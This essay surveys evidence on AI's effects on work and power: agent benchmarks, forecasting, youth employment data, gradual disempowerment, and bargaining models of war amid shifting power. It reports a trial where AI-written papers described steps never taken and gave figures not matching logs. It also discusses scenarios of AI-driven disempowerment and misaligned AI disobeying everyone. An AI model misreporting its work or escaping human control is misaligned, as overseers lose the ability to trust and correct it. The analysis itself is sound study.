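Employers who can't easily check results need agents that rarely fail. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for unclear requests and faulty tools. Forecasts based on benchmarks imply tasks of six to nine hours at the same success rate. Part of the gap exists because experts in a field work much faster than the generally skilled programmers who set the benchmark times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

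Claude led 26% of research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic withheld from the public much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think higher spending explains much of the gain.

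### Designing experiments and choosing questions

OpenAI's researchers told interviewers that agents still lack judgment about research. Two tests suggest that agents lack some kinds of this judgment but have others.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI designs experiments once someone has chosen the problem. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, either the AI or a human expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. The same coding agent did the programming in both cases, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of H100 time and 120 hours of elapsed time.

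Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the AI with the best of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the expert's score with about 43% of the computing time. An AI run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

Since December 2025, the best models have doubled in efficiency about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. They reach a good result sooner, but their final scores are still rising at the old pace. The test averaged only three experts per task, so it can't show how AI compares with the strongest researchers in the field.

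Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether AI can tell which projects are worth doing. Experienced AI safety researchers compared 92 pairs of research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Other researchers agreed with their choices 77% of the time, while the best model agreed 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar weakness in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

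AI also struggles to complete a scientific project and report it honestly. Inc. Russia describes a trial at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems each worked on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and 114 failed a check for scientific integrity. Most of those 114 described steps that the AI had never taken, and others gave figures that did not match its logs.

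GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check, but it was also the judge. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Made-up steps look like finished work, so an employer has to pay someone to read the logs as well as the paper.

### Forecasting

Forecasting allows a fairer comparison because everyone answers the same questions and is scored against what happens. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by about 20 points.

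In the spring 2026 round, for example, Metaculus entered or admitted 173 bots, which answered 297 questions on topics such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries. The professionals answered 99 of those questions and were compared only with the bots that finished in the top ten. A high finish takes luck as well as skill, so this choice probably overstates the bots' skill a little.

In a second contest, AI also likely matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI system, Cassi, scored slightly higher than the superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. But if the two were equally accurate, Cassi would still lead by at least that much in 41% of such contests.

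On some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price in a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters (84%) did worse on those questions than the market price, and that none demonstrably did better. For questions with an active market, no AI or professional has yet shown that their forecasts are worth paying for. AI would have an advantage on the many questions that no market covers, because an organisation could ask it thousands of them without hiring a team.

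### Long office tasks and physical work

AI does much better at short office tasks, such as a two-line reply, than at long ones, such as a month-long audit. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure between August and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

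Scores are far lower on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November to test AI on long professional tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law and hardware design. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 12% at $51 a task, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% at $16, and GPT-6 Astra 9.6% at $54. If those scores were success rates, a completed task would cost about $430 with Opus and $150 with Carbon, but some tasks earn partial credit, so the real figures could be quite different. A lawyer's or engineer's time on a long project can easily cost more than $430, so price isn't the main obstacle. The bigger problem is that the work is of little use to an employer who can't tell which tenth of it is good.

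Physical work lies mostly outside these contests. A language model can plan a house move but can't carry a wardrobe, and most researchers who rate occupations by exposure to AI place home health aides near the bottom. Those ratings cover only language models, and a robot that could safely lift and wash patients would change the outlook for aides even if language models never improved. Until such robots are common, full replacement is a less immediate prospect than the one Carl Shulman raised, in which people do manual work under the direction of AI.

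### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

To see whether AI was replacing people on a large scale, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, checked whether employers needed fewer workers, using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

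| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

The study's best-known figure, from the last two rows, is a 19% shortfall in employment among young people in exposed occupations. For every 100 employed when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their numbers had grown like those of their less exposed peers. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

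A gap of this size barely affects total employment. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. Even if two thirds of them worked in exposed occupations, the missing jobs would be only about 1% of the total.

Employers have mostly reduced hiring instead of dismissing people, much as horse owners stopped breeding horses. A slowdown in hiring shows up quickly among workers aged 22 to 25, because everyone ages out of that group within four years. Base pay has hardly changed, unlike in the bargaining example, where the worker kept the job but the wage fell. But the figures exclude bonuses and shares, and firms often find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut its salary.

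The pattern across occupations is consistent with AI affecting jobs. Young software developers and customer service workers have lost many jobs, while the number of older workers in those occupations has grown. Among home health aides, employment has grown most for the young. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use to separate occupations where users hand over whole tasks from those where they work on tasks with the AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users hand over whole tasks, while employment was flat or rising in the others, especially for experienced workers.

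In *AI Needs to Help Young Workers*, Khurana (2026) describes the same thing from his work on companies' use of AI. Firms automate the routine tasks they used to give interns, and then don't create the junior jobs. He cites a study of customer support that found the largest productivity gains among novices. AI may therefore help beginners most at the firms that still hire them, while making other firms less willing to hire them.

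### Interest rates, education and older trends

ChatGPT appeared while interest rates were rising sharply, and higher rates discourage hiring. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for exposure to interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked.

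Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many exposed occupations require a degree, and the gap shrinks when occupations with similar levels of education are compared. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. AI may also have weakened it, since universities teach the kind of written, codified knowledge that language models learn best. Payroll records can't show which explanation is right.

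The timing is some of the strongest evidence against a large early effect. With the broadest set of controls, the decline in employment in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that the earlier declines probably had other causes. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged around the time of the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022, however, young workers in exposed jobs were back at roughly their old relative position, so the later fall isn't just a return to normal.

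National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace most of the difference to education, health care and public administration. They also found that adjusting for each firm's overall hiring leaves the estimates pointing in the same direction but makes them depend more on the exact method. ADP's customers include too many large firms and manufacturers to represent the whole country, and the records can't show whether a graduate who misses out on one of these jobs finds a good one elsewhere. The researchers describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

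### The labour share

Khurana reports that the share of American national income paid to workers has fallen to its lowest level since records began in 1947, while profit margins have grown. This might look like early confirmation of Restrepo's model, which predicts that workers' share will fall once AI can do all the work that growth depends on.

The missing junior jobs are much too few to explain a large fall in the labour share. If they make up 1% of employment and firms kept all the wages as profit, a labour share of 60% would drop by about 0.6 percentage points. The true effect would be smaller, because young people earn less than average and many of those affected work elsewhere. AI could also lower the share in other ways, for example by raising chip companies' profits or by letting firms produce more with the same staff. But in Autor and Kausik's data, the American labour share was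 already falling before 2019, and if that trend continued, it would eventually reach a record low even without AI. The share also moves with the business cycle and with the market power of large firms.

### What economists expect

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. In a statement announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), they asked governments and companies to prepare and to steer AI towards helping people. Brynjolfsson organised the statement with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham.

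The signatures show that economists take the possibility seriously, but they aren't evidence that it is happening. Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, was about to publish data showing no widespread job losses. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. Some signers work for companies that build AI, including Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, and executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

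A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains. Someone can hold any of these views and still sign, because a transformation could leave total employment unchanged while many people lose the occupations they trained for.

### Replacement or assistance

Answering colleagues' technical questions is the clearest case so far of AI replacing human work. Andy Jones described this happening at Anthropic, and something similar happened at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. AI had taken over the task, but the team's members kept their jobs and moved on to improving other systems. In customer service and junior programming, payroll data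 are consistent with companies using AI instead of hiring people, though they don't prove it.

In research, the evidence suggests that AI is assisting people. AI can already design and run many experiments better than experts, but people still choose most of the questions and catch the false reports. Interviewees at OpenAI said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, and that the company's agent Codex helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

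When 101 people at OpenAI were asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. This shows how much they value the agents, but not whether the agents replace colleagues. A carpenter might give up an assistant to keep an electric saw, but would still have to operate the saw.

An experiment could test whether AI agents are replacing people or assisting them. A large company could give new agents to a random half of its offices, then measure output, hiring and pay in all of them for two years. If the offices with agents produced as much as the others with fewer new staff, and got the same results when experienced people stopped checking the work, the agents would be replacing people. If output rose and those offices kept hiring, or paid experienced staff more, the agents would be assisting them. Comparing firms that choose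 to adopt AI with firms that don't is easier, but fast-growing firms may adopt it first, which would make AI look better for jobs than it is.

Even the experiment would miss jobs lost at competitors that the company undercuts. Payroll data are more useful for detecting those losses, especially data on experienced workers in occupations where AI does whole tasks. Their employment has held up since 2022. If their employment began to fall behind that of similar workers elsewhere while their industries kept growing, a pause in junior hiring could no longer explain the pattern.

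## Whether owning the machines keeps people powerful

Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs so far. Even if AI took over nearly all work, including soldiering, people would still own the machines, and in democracies they would still choose the government. Pensioners already live much like this. They do no paid work, but the law protects their savings and politicians compete for their votes.

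### A small share of a vast economy

Income from compute goes to whoever owns it, so even a small shareholder would get richer as the stock of chips grew. People who own nothing would need help from the state, and Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that this help could be generous. Governments already redistribute a significant part of national output, and in some places public spending equals half of it. If output grew a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing the same percentage, people would be hundreds of times richer on average.

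Suppose a country produces $50,000 per person a year and divides a small part of it equally among its citizens.

| Growth of the economy | Output per person | Payment if the state shares 1% | Payment if the state shares 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 100-fold | $5 million | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 1,000-fold | $50 million | $500,000 | $5 million |

In the bottom row, a 1% share gives each citizen ten times what the country now produces per person. But the money would go further on some things than on others. If land rents had risen a thousandfold along with output, $500,000 would rent only as much land as $500 does today.

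Shulman expects democracies to redistribute more than they do now. High taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and investing, but a government can auction the right to use land or minerals without reducing the supply of either. He imagines a voter who could earn $500,000 a year from work but $100 million from a share of the income from natural resources, and he thinks people would vote for the share by a wide margin. Land is unevenly divided between countries, with about 8,000 people per square kilometre in Singapore and only a few in Canada and Australia. But most of the resources Shulman has in mind lie outside any state's territory, so governments could agree to divide them by population.

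AI could also help owners exercise control. A small shareholder can't read every company report or hire a lawyer to challenge the board, but an AI could do the reading and the legal work cheaply. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people might gain control over events by handing decisions to AI that does what they want, because it could handle complex problems better than they can.

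Ownership depends on the state, because a share or a land title is worth something only if courts and police enforce it. People who lose their savings today can go back to work, but people who could no longer earn a wage would have no other income if they lost their dividends or state payments.

### Governments that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states would lose their reasons to look after such people. They say powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power. AI would remove the financial reason.

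Suppose a year of school costs the government $10,000 and adds $50,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $15,000, so the year of school pays for itself. If AI cuts the value of the pupil's extra skill by nine tenths, the treasury gets back only $1,500. A government that cared only about revenue would close the school and spend the money on data centres.

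Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and many of them neglect their people. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to supply a growing share of government revenue, and they suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to start resembling those of oil states.

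Oil money doesn't always have this effect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had natural resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman's record makes it hard to believe the claim in *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, that most citizens of oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty.

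Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who found that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. People in two equally wealthy countries lived very differently because one ruler had more reason to fear the public. If robots made revolt hopeless, autocrats would lose this reason to provide for people who depended on them.

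Democracies have done better. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen.

Norway is only a partial test, because oil provides about 30% of the government's revenue. Most of the rest depends on productive citizens, and the state also needs people to staff its army and offices. Every democracy so far has needed its people for something. Oil also runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. AI would give governments no such reason. The oil states are therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a large source of easy money, but weak evidence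 that they could survive the state no longer needing its population.

### Strikes, taxes and the refusal to fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, campaigning and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and markets need them to function. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, for example, had reason to build schools and extend the vote. The influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far.

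A strike works by stopping production. Once AI does nearly all the work, as in Restrepo's model, output barely falls even if half the workers stay home. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, says that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent unrest, which threatened their factories as well as their lives. Factories run by robots would keep producing during such unrest.

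Taxes give citizens leverage because a government that relies on tax revenue has to keep people productive and fairly willing to pay. Carvalho warns that the rich could also become harder to tax. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on the factory's profits, and the family's cooks and gardeners pay tax on their wages. If the factory switched to making robots that cooked for the family and grew its food, there would be no sales or wages to tax. The government could still tax the land and the factory, as Shulman's auctions would in effect do, but it would have to be willing to confront the owners.

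Rulers have also always needed people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Robots would not refuse unless someone had designed them to. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that robot police could obey only the president, or could answer to a parliament or a larger electorate as well. Whoever made that choice first might be able to make it very hard to reverse. Shulman thinks AI could go from marginal in military affairs to controlling nearly all military power within one election cycle.

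Governments can weaken protest even while the police are human. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helped suppress further unrest.

People would still have the vote, but election results have to be enforced. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would otherwise stop obeying. People could also emigrate, which Shulman thinks would limit abuses, since even a callous dictator might lose little by letting them go. But another country would have to take them, and Drago and Laine point out that countries accept immigrants mainly for the economic benefits of their work. If AI did that work, countries would have less reason to let anyone in.

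### Shares without a say

People could lose influence even if the state protected their property perfectly. Tax Research UK's *I was asked recently to discuss employee share ownership schemes* (2026) objects to such schemes on the grounds that "ownership without control is not power". Employees usually get a small minority stake, which may pay dividends but almost never gives them a real say in what the company does.

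Carvalho gives an example of how an investor can control much more than they own. The investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth a combined $300 billion, but has a claim to only about $90 billion of it. The other shareholders have a claim to the remaining 70% and can be outvoted on everything. If most people held their AI shares on those terms, they could live very well and still have no influence over what the machines did.

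In his main scenario, a government that fears falling behind a rival exempts its AI companies from ordinary rules, finances them and protects their secrets. The companies then buy up land, power stations and chip makers. A customer that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around one company's AI can't easily leave when the price goes up. The AI companies could even cut off a whole country, which would amount to a national strike, something workers would no longer have the power to do.

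Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome. It would be less likely if capable AI were cheap to build and run, which he thought more plausible after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Evidence since then is mixed. Several developers have stayed close behind the leaders, but a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Competition would not remove the whole danger, because people with enough money to buy AI would no longer need workers, even if a hundred firms sold it at low prices.

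### Losing power to a few people or to AI

In the dangers described so far, somebody stays in charge, whether a dictator or the owners of a few companies. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future in which everyone, including the owners, loses power to AI systems. No AI has to rebel, and each step toward this future makes sense to the person who takes it. Firms that review every decision lose business to firms that let AI decide. Politicians ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. AI produces most of what people read and watch, and so shapes what they want.

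Suppose two investment funds start at the same size. The owners of one check every decision, and it grows 10% a year. The owners of the other leave everything to AI, and it grows 20%. After 20 years, the closely supervised fund holds 15% of their combined wealth, down from half, even though nobody has stolen anything and people still own every share of both funds.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The payments in the bottom row of the table could leave people in either situation, depending on what land and food cost.

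They also doubt that one institution can make up for another's failure. If the state taxes AI and supports its citizens, people come to depend on the state for income just as it stops needing their taxes. They then have to rely more on their political power to make up for the economic power they lost, while AI is weakening their political power too.

Davidson guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If AI does what its owners want, they can ask it where events are heading and change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly distinguishes disempowerment from ordinary delegation, in which people hand over decisions and can take them back. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

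By that test, the owners of the faster fund still have power if they can replace the AI or change its instructions. But taking back control would halve their growth, and rivals who left their own AI in charge would overtake them. Owners might therefore keep the right to intervene but never find a good time to use it. They could solve this only if they and their rivals agreed to slow down, or if a government required them to.

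British monarchs kept their title after losing the power that came with it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. The history also supports the sceptics, though, because Parliament won much of its power openly, through a civil war and a revolution.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A war, a financial crash or a public backlash could interrupt that progress and give people a chance to change course. But governments also tend to take emergency powers during such events, so an interruption could just as easily help a small group take control.

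Obedient AI makes it less likely that all people lose control to machines, but more likely that most people lose it to a dictator, who would have soldiers that never refuse an order. AI with its own aims might disobey everyone, including the dictator, and might not keep any bargain with people. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a cruel dictator losing control of society is morally different from a democracy losing it.

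A comment in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says the sides may disagree about whether everyone would get an AI that represented their interests, and about whether having one would be enough to keep people in control, even if they also kept their assets. The evidence on wealth and compute gives good reason to doubt that everyone would get an equally capable AI. The second question is much less clear, because the answer depends on how much people would have to give up to stay in control.

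### Giving everyone a share

The simplest remedy is to spread ownership before AI makes most work worthless. A fund like Norway's could buy shares in AI companies and pay every citizen a dividend. At a 4% return, $300,000 per person would pay $12,000 a year, and the payment would grow if the companies did. *Position* proposes raising the money through its token tax instead, and argues that governments must pass the tax before they lose the incentive to help their citizens.

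*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to fears of an AI oligarchy by arguing that governments can redistribute the profits from automation and that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. This is a good answer to concerns about poverty, but it assumes people will keep the political power that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

In the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge accepts that people might live well off the AI economy as rentiers, and that this may be close to the best outcome for humans, but denies that ownership would be enough to protect them. A fund would do more to preserve people's influence if citizens could direct how it voted its shares, though it would still rely on a government that honoured the arrangement.

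Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, running companies or sitting on their boards. Such a ban would have few downsides now, and humans would keep legal title to everything, even if human directors merely signed what AI recommended.

### An AI for each person

Drago and Laine put more hope in AI that individuals control. In the near term, they want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them. This would keep people useful for longer and give more of them time to gain a stake in the AI economy. Later, each person would have AI agents that had learned their judgment and local knowledge. The agents would earn money for that person, and the state would tax the person's income.

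This works as long as the person's knowledge adds something. Once an agent has learned everything its owner knows about the local property market, it can do the work without the owner. The income then comes from the compute the agent runs on, so people with more compute earn more, and the outcome again depends on who owns the machines. Drago and Laine accept that keeping people useful is not a permanent solution, but they think a few extra years would be valuable.

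They also worry about an AI that can do a skilled job for about $20,000 a year. A company would pay that to replace an employee, but most individuals couldn't afford it. If prices keep falling at their recent rate, the same AI would cost between $200 and $800 a year after two years, so this problem should be brief. The gap in access to the newest and most expensive models could last much longer.

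Giving everyone powerful AI also helps people who want to release a virus or attack a power grid. Drago and Laine therefore want governments to fund defences first, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. They fear that a catastrophe would otherwise persuade the public to let one authority control AI.

### Stronger democratic institutions

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from resource-rich democracies, and it suggests that institutions need to be strong before the wealth arrives. Carvalho would start with competition law. Regulators now mostly consider whether a merger would raise prices for customers, and he wants them to consider how much of the whole economy one person or company would control, including through chains of 51% stakes. This would revive the original purpose of the American antitrust law of 1890, whose main author, Senator John Sherman, compared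 the heads of industrial monopolies to kings. AI companies would have plenty of money to lobby against the change.

Competition law doesn't settle who commands the robots. Shulman suggests requiring broad agreement, perhaps a supermajority that includes opposition parties, on how developers train the most advanced AI systems and whom those systems obey. Legislatures could set the rules in advance and give the highest courts immediate authority over disputes. If a president ordered robot police to break up a lawful protest, the robots would need approval that the president couldn't give alone.

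This is the most promising of the proposals because it would replace the soldier's power to refuse, which property and personal AI can't do. It would work only if engineers could build machines that reliably follow such a rule, and outsiders could check that they had. Legislators would have to act while most soldiers were still human, because whoever commanded a robot army could ignore a law passed afterwards.

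## Whether agreements can hold as the balance of power shifts

Even if legislators decided in time who commands robot soldiers, the law might not last. A side that is gaining power has good reason to promise restraint while it is weak, and less reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in disputes between states, where no court can enforce a deal.

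### Why rivals usually settle

War destroys lives and property, so two enemies could both do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division they expect fighting to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they sometimes fail to agree.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. War would cost each of them 10, and the weaker side has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize. The weaker side then expects 20 − 10 = 10 from war, and the stronger side expects 80 − 10 = 70. Any division that gives the weaker side more than 10 and less than 30 is better for both than war, because it splits between them the 20 that war would have wasted.

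Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon argues that rivals can usually get around this by adding a payment, taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when a prize can't be divided, some agreement is always better for both sides than a costly war, and the difficulty is getting them to abide by it.

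That leaves two main reasons for rational enemies to go to war. They may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

If both sides were certain of winning, each would insist on at least 90 of the 100, and no division could satisfy them. Something like this happened in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew much more about both armies but could not safely share what it knew. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it. Secret AI capabilities would create the same difficulty. A state could prove that it can shut down a rival's power grid by revealing the security hole it would use, but the rival would then close the hole.

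### A bargain over two rounds

Lack of trust can cause a war even when both sides agree exactly on the odds. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a prize of 100. If the sides fight in the first round, the winner keeps both prizes and each side loses 10 from the fighting. The rising side would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first round and 0.8 in the second.

By fighting now, the declining side expects

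0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.

To prevent this, the rising side can hand over the whole first prize, worth 100, and promise a generous share of the second. But by the time the second prize is divided, the rising side could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would not settle for less, and the declining side can count on at most 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to the declining side, so it fights.

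War leaves both sides worse off than a binding agreement would. If the rising side could bind itself to hand over 60 of the second prize, the declining side would get 160 in total and the rising side 40, compared with 150 and 30 from war. This is a commitment problem, in which the sides fail to agree because one of them can't bind itself to keep the terms later.

If the rising side's chance of winning in the second round is q, and q is at least 0.4, the declining side can get at most 210 − 100q from peace.

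| Rising side's later chance of winning | Most that peace can give the declining side | What it expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 130 | 150 |
| 1.0 | 110 | 150 |

Peace is possible as long as the rising side's later chance of winning is no higher than 0.6. Powell's general rule is that war follows when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows by more than war would waste. Here the rising side could secure 30 by fighting now and 70 by fighting later, a gain of 40, while war wastes only 20.

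The threshold is 0.6 if the rising side concedes as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's own model, the rising side demands as much as it can get, so the declining side would get only 10 in the second round and the threshold would fall to 0.4.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not necessarily because it expects an attack. In his example, the 1991 Gulf War, nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much more of the Gulf's oil would have had considerable leverage over countries that depended on that oil.

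Powell also analyses rivals who will face each other indefinitely and care about the distant future. The prize in a single round is then too small to give the declining side much reason to wait. If war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, the declining side fights when the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than d/(1 − d).

| Share of the stakes that war destroys | Jump in the chance of winning that leads to war |
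|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 33% | More than 50 points |
| 50% | None is large enough |

By this formula, nuclear deterrence also makes agreements safer, because a war that would destroy half of what the two sides are fighting over is never worth starting. If AI let one side disarm the other with little damage, d would fall, and much smaller shifts in power could lead to war.

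An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. If two sides dispute a prize worth 100 and war would cost each side 10, no division is stable when attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this alone has started many wars, since even in July 1914 Europe's leaders did not reason that one side would attack whatever terms it was offered. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of possible deals. Cyberattacks that worked only against an unprepared enemy could narrow it further.

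A smooth shift in power is less likely to cause a war, but it doesn't protect the weaker side's share. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states divide territory, and each gain makes a state a little stronger. If power grows smoothly with territory, the rising state keeps asking for slightly more, and giving in is never worse for the other state than fighting. The two never go to war, but no division of territory lasts. People could lose ground to AI systems in the same way, through a long series of concessions that each seemed better than a fight.

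### States that fear a rival's AI

A state starts a preventive war to keep a rival from growing stronger. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. Fearon, however, thinks that Germany's fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war by itself.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. If one did break out, they think a state would more likely have started it to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The bargaining model suggests that this is because a state that has AGI while its rival is about to catch up has the most to lose from waiting, and may never again have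 such a good chance of winning. A state trying to stop a rival from building the first AGI would have to attack an equal or stronger opponent over a technology that nobody had yet seen in use.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette's assessment at the low end of published views and that of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would show restraint, by which they mean not threatening another state's survival even if AI made it easy to do so.

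A public promise will restrain an aggressive government only if the government would lose more by breaking it, for example in reputation, than it would gain by conquest. A damaged reputation would matter less once the country no longer needed allies or trade. Countries also change leaders, and the prospect of overwhelming power might change what existing leaders want.

A government can't prove its good intentions to rivals by spending money in advance. A peaceful government would pay to avoid a preventive attack, but an aggressive one would have even more reason to pay, because it would also gain the chance to conquer its rivals later.

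Patell and Guest see more promise in putting something valuable under another country's control. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could destroy them. To avoid losing the chips, the United States would have to seize them at the same moment it attacked the rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

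This would restrain the United States only while the chips remained valuable to it. If they made up a tenth of its computing capacity and the rest then grew tenfold, their share would fall to about 1%. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, but a government confident of winning could stop adding to it. The deposit could still give rivals time to catch up or governments time to negotiate something more durable. Patell and Guest note that restraint might not have to last forever.

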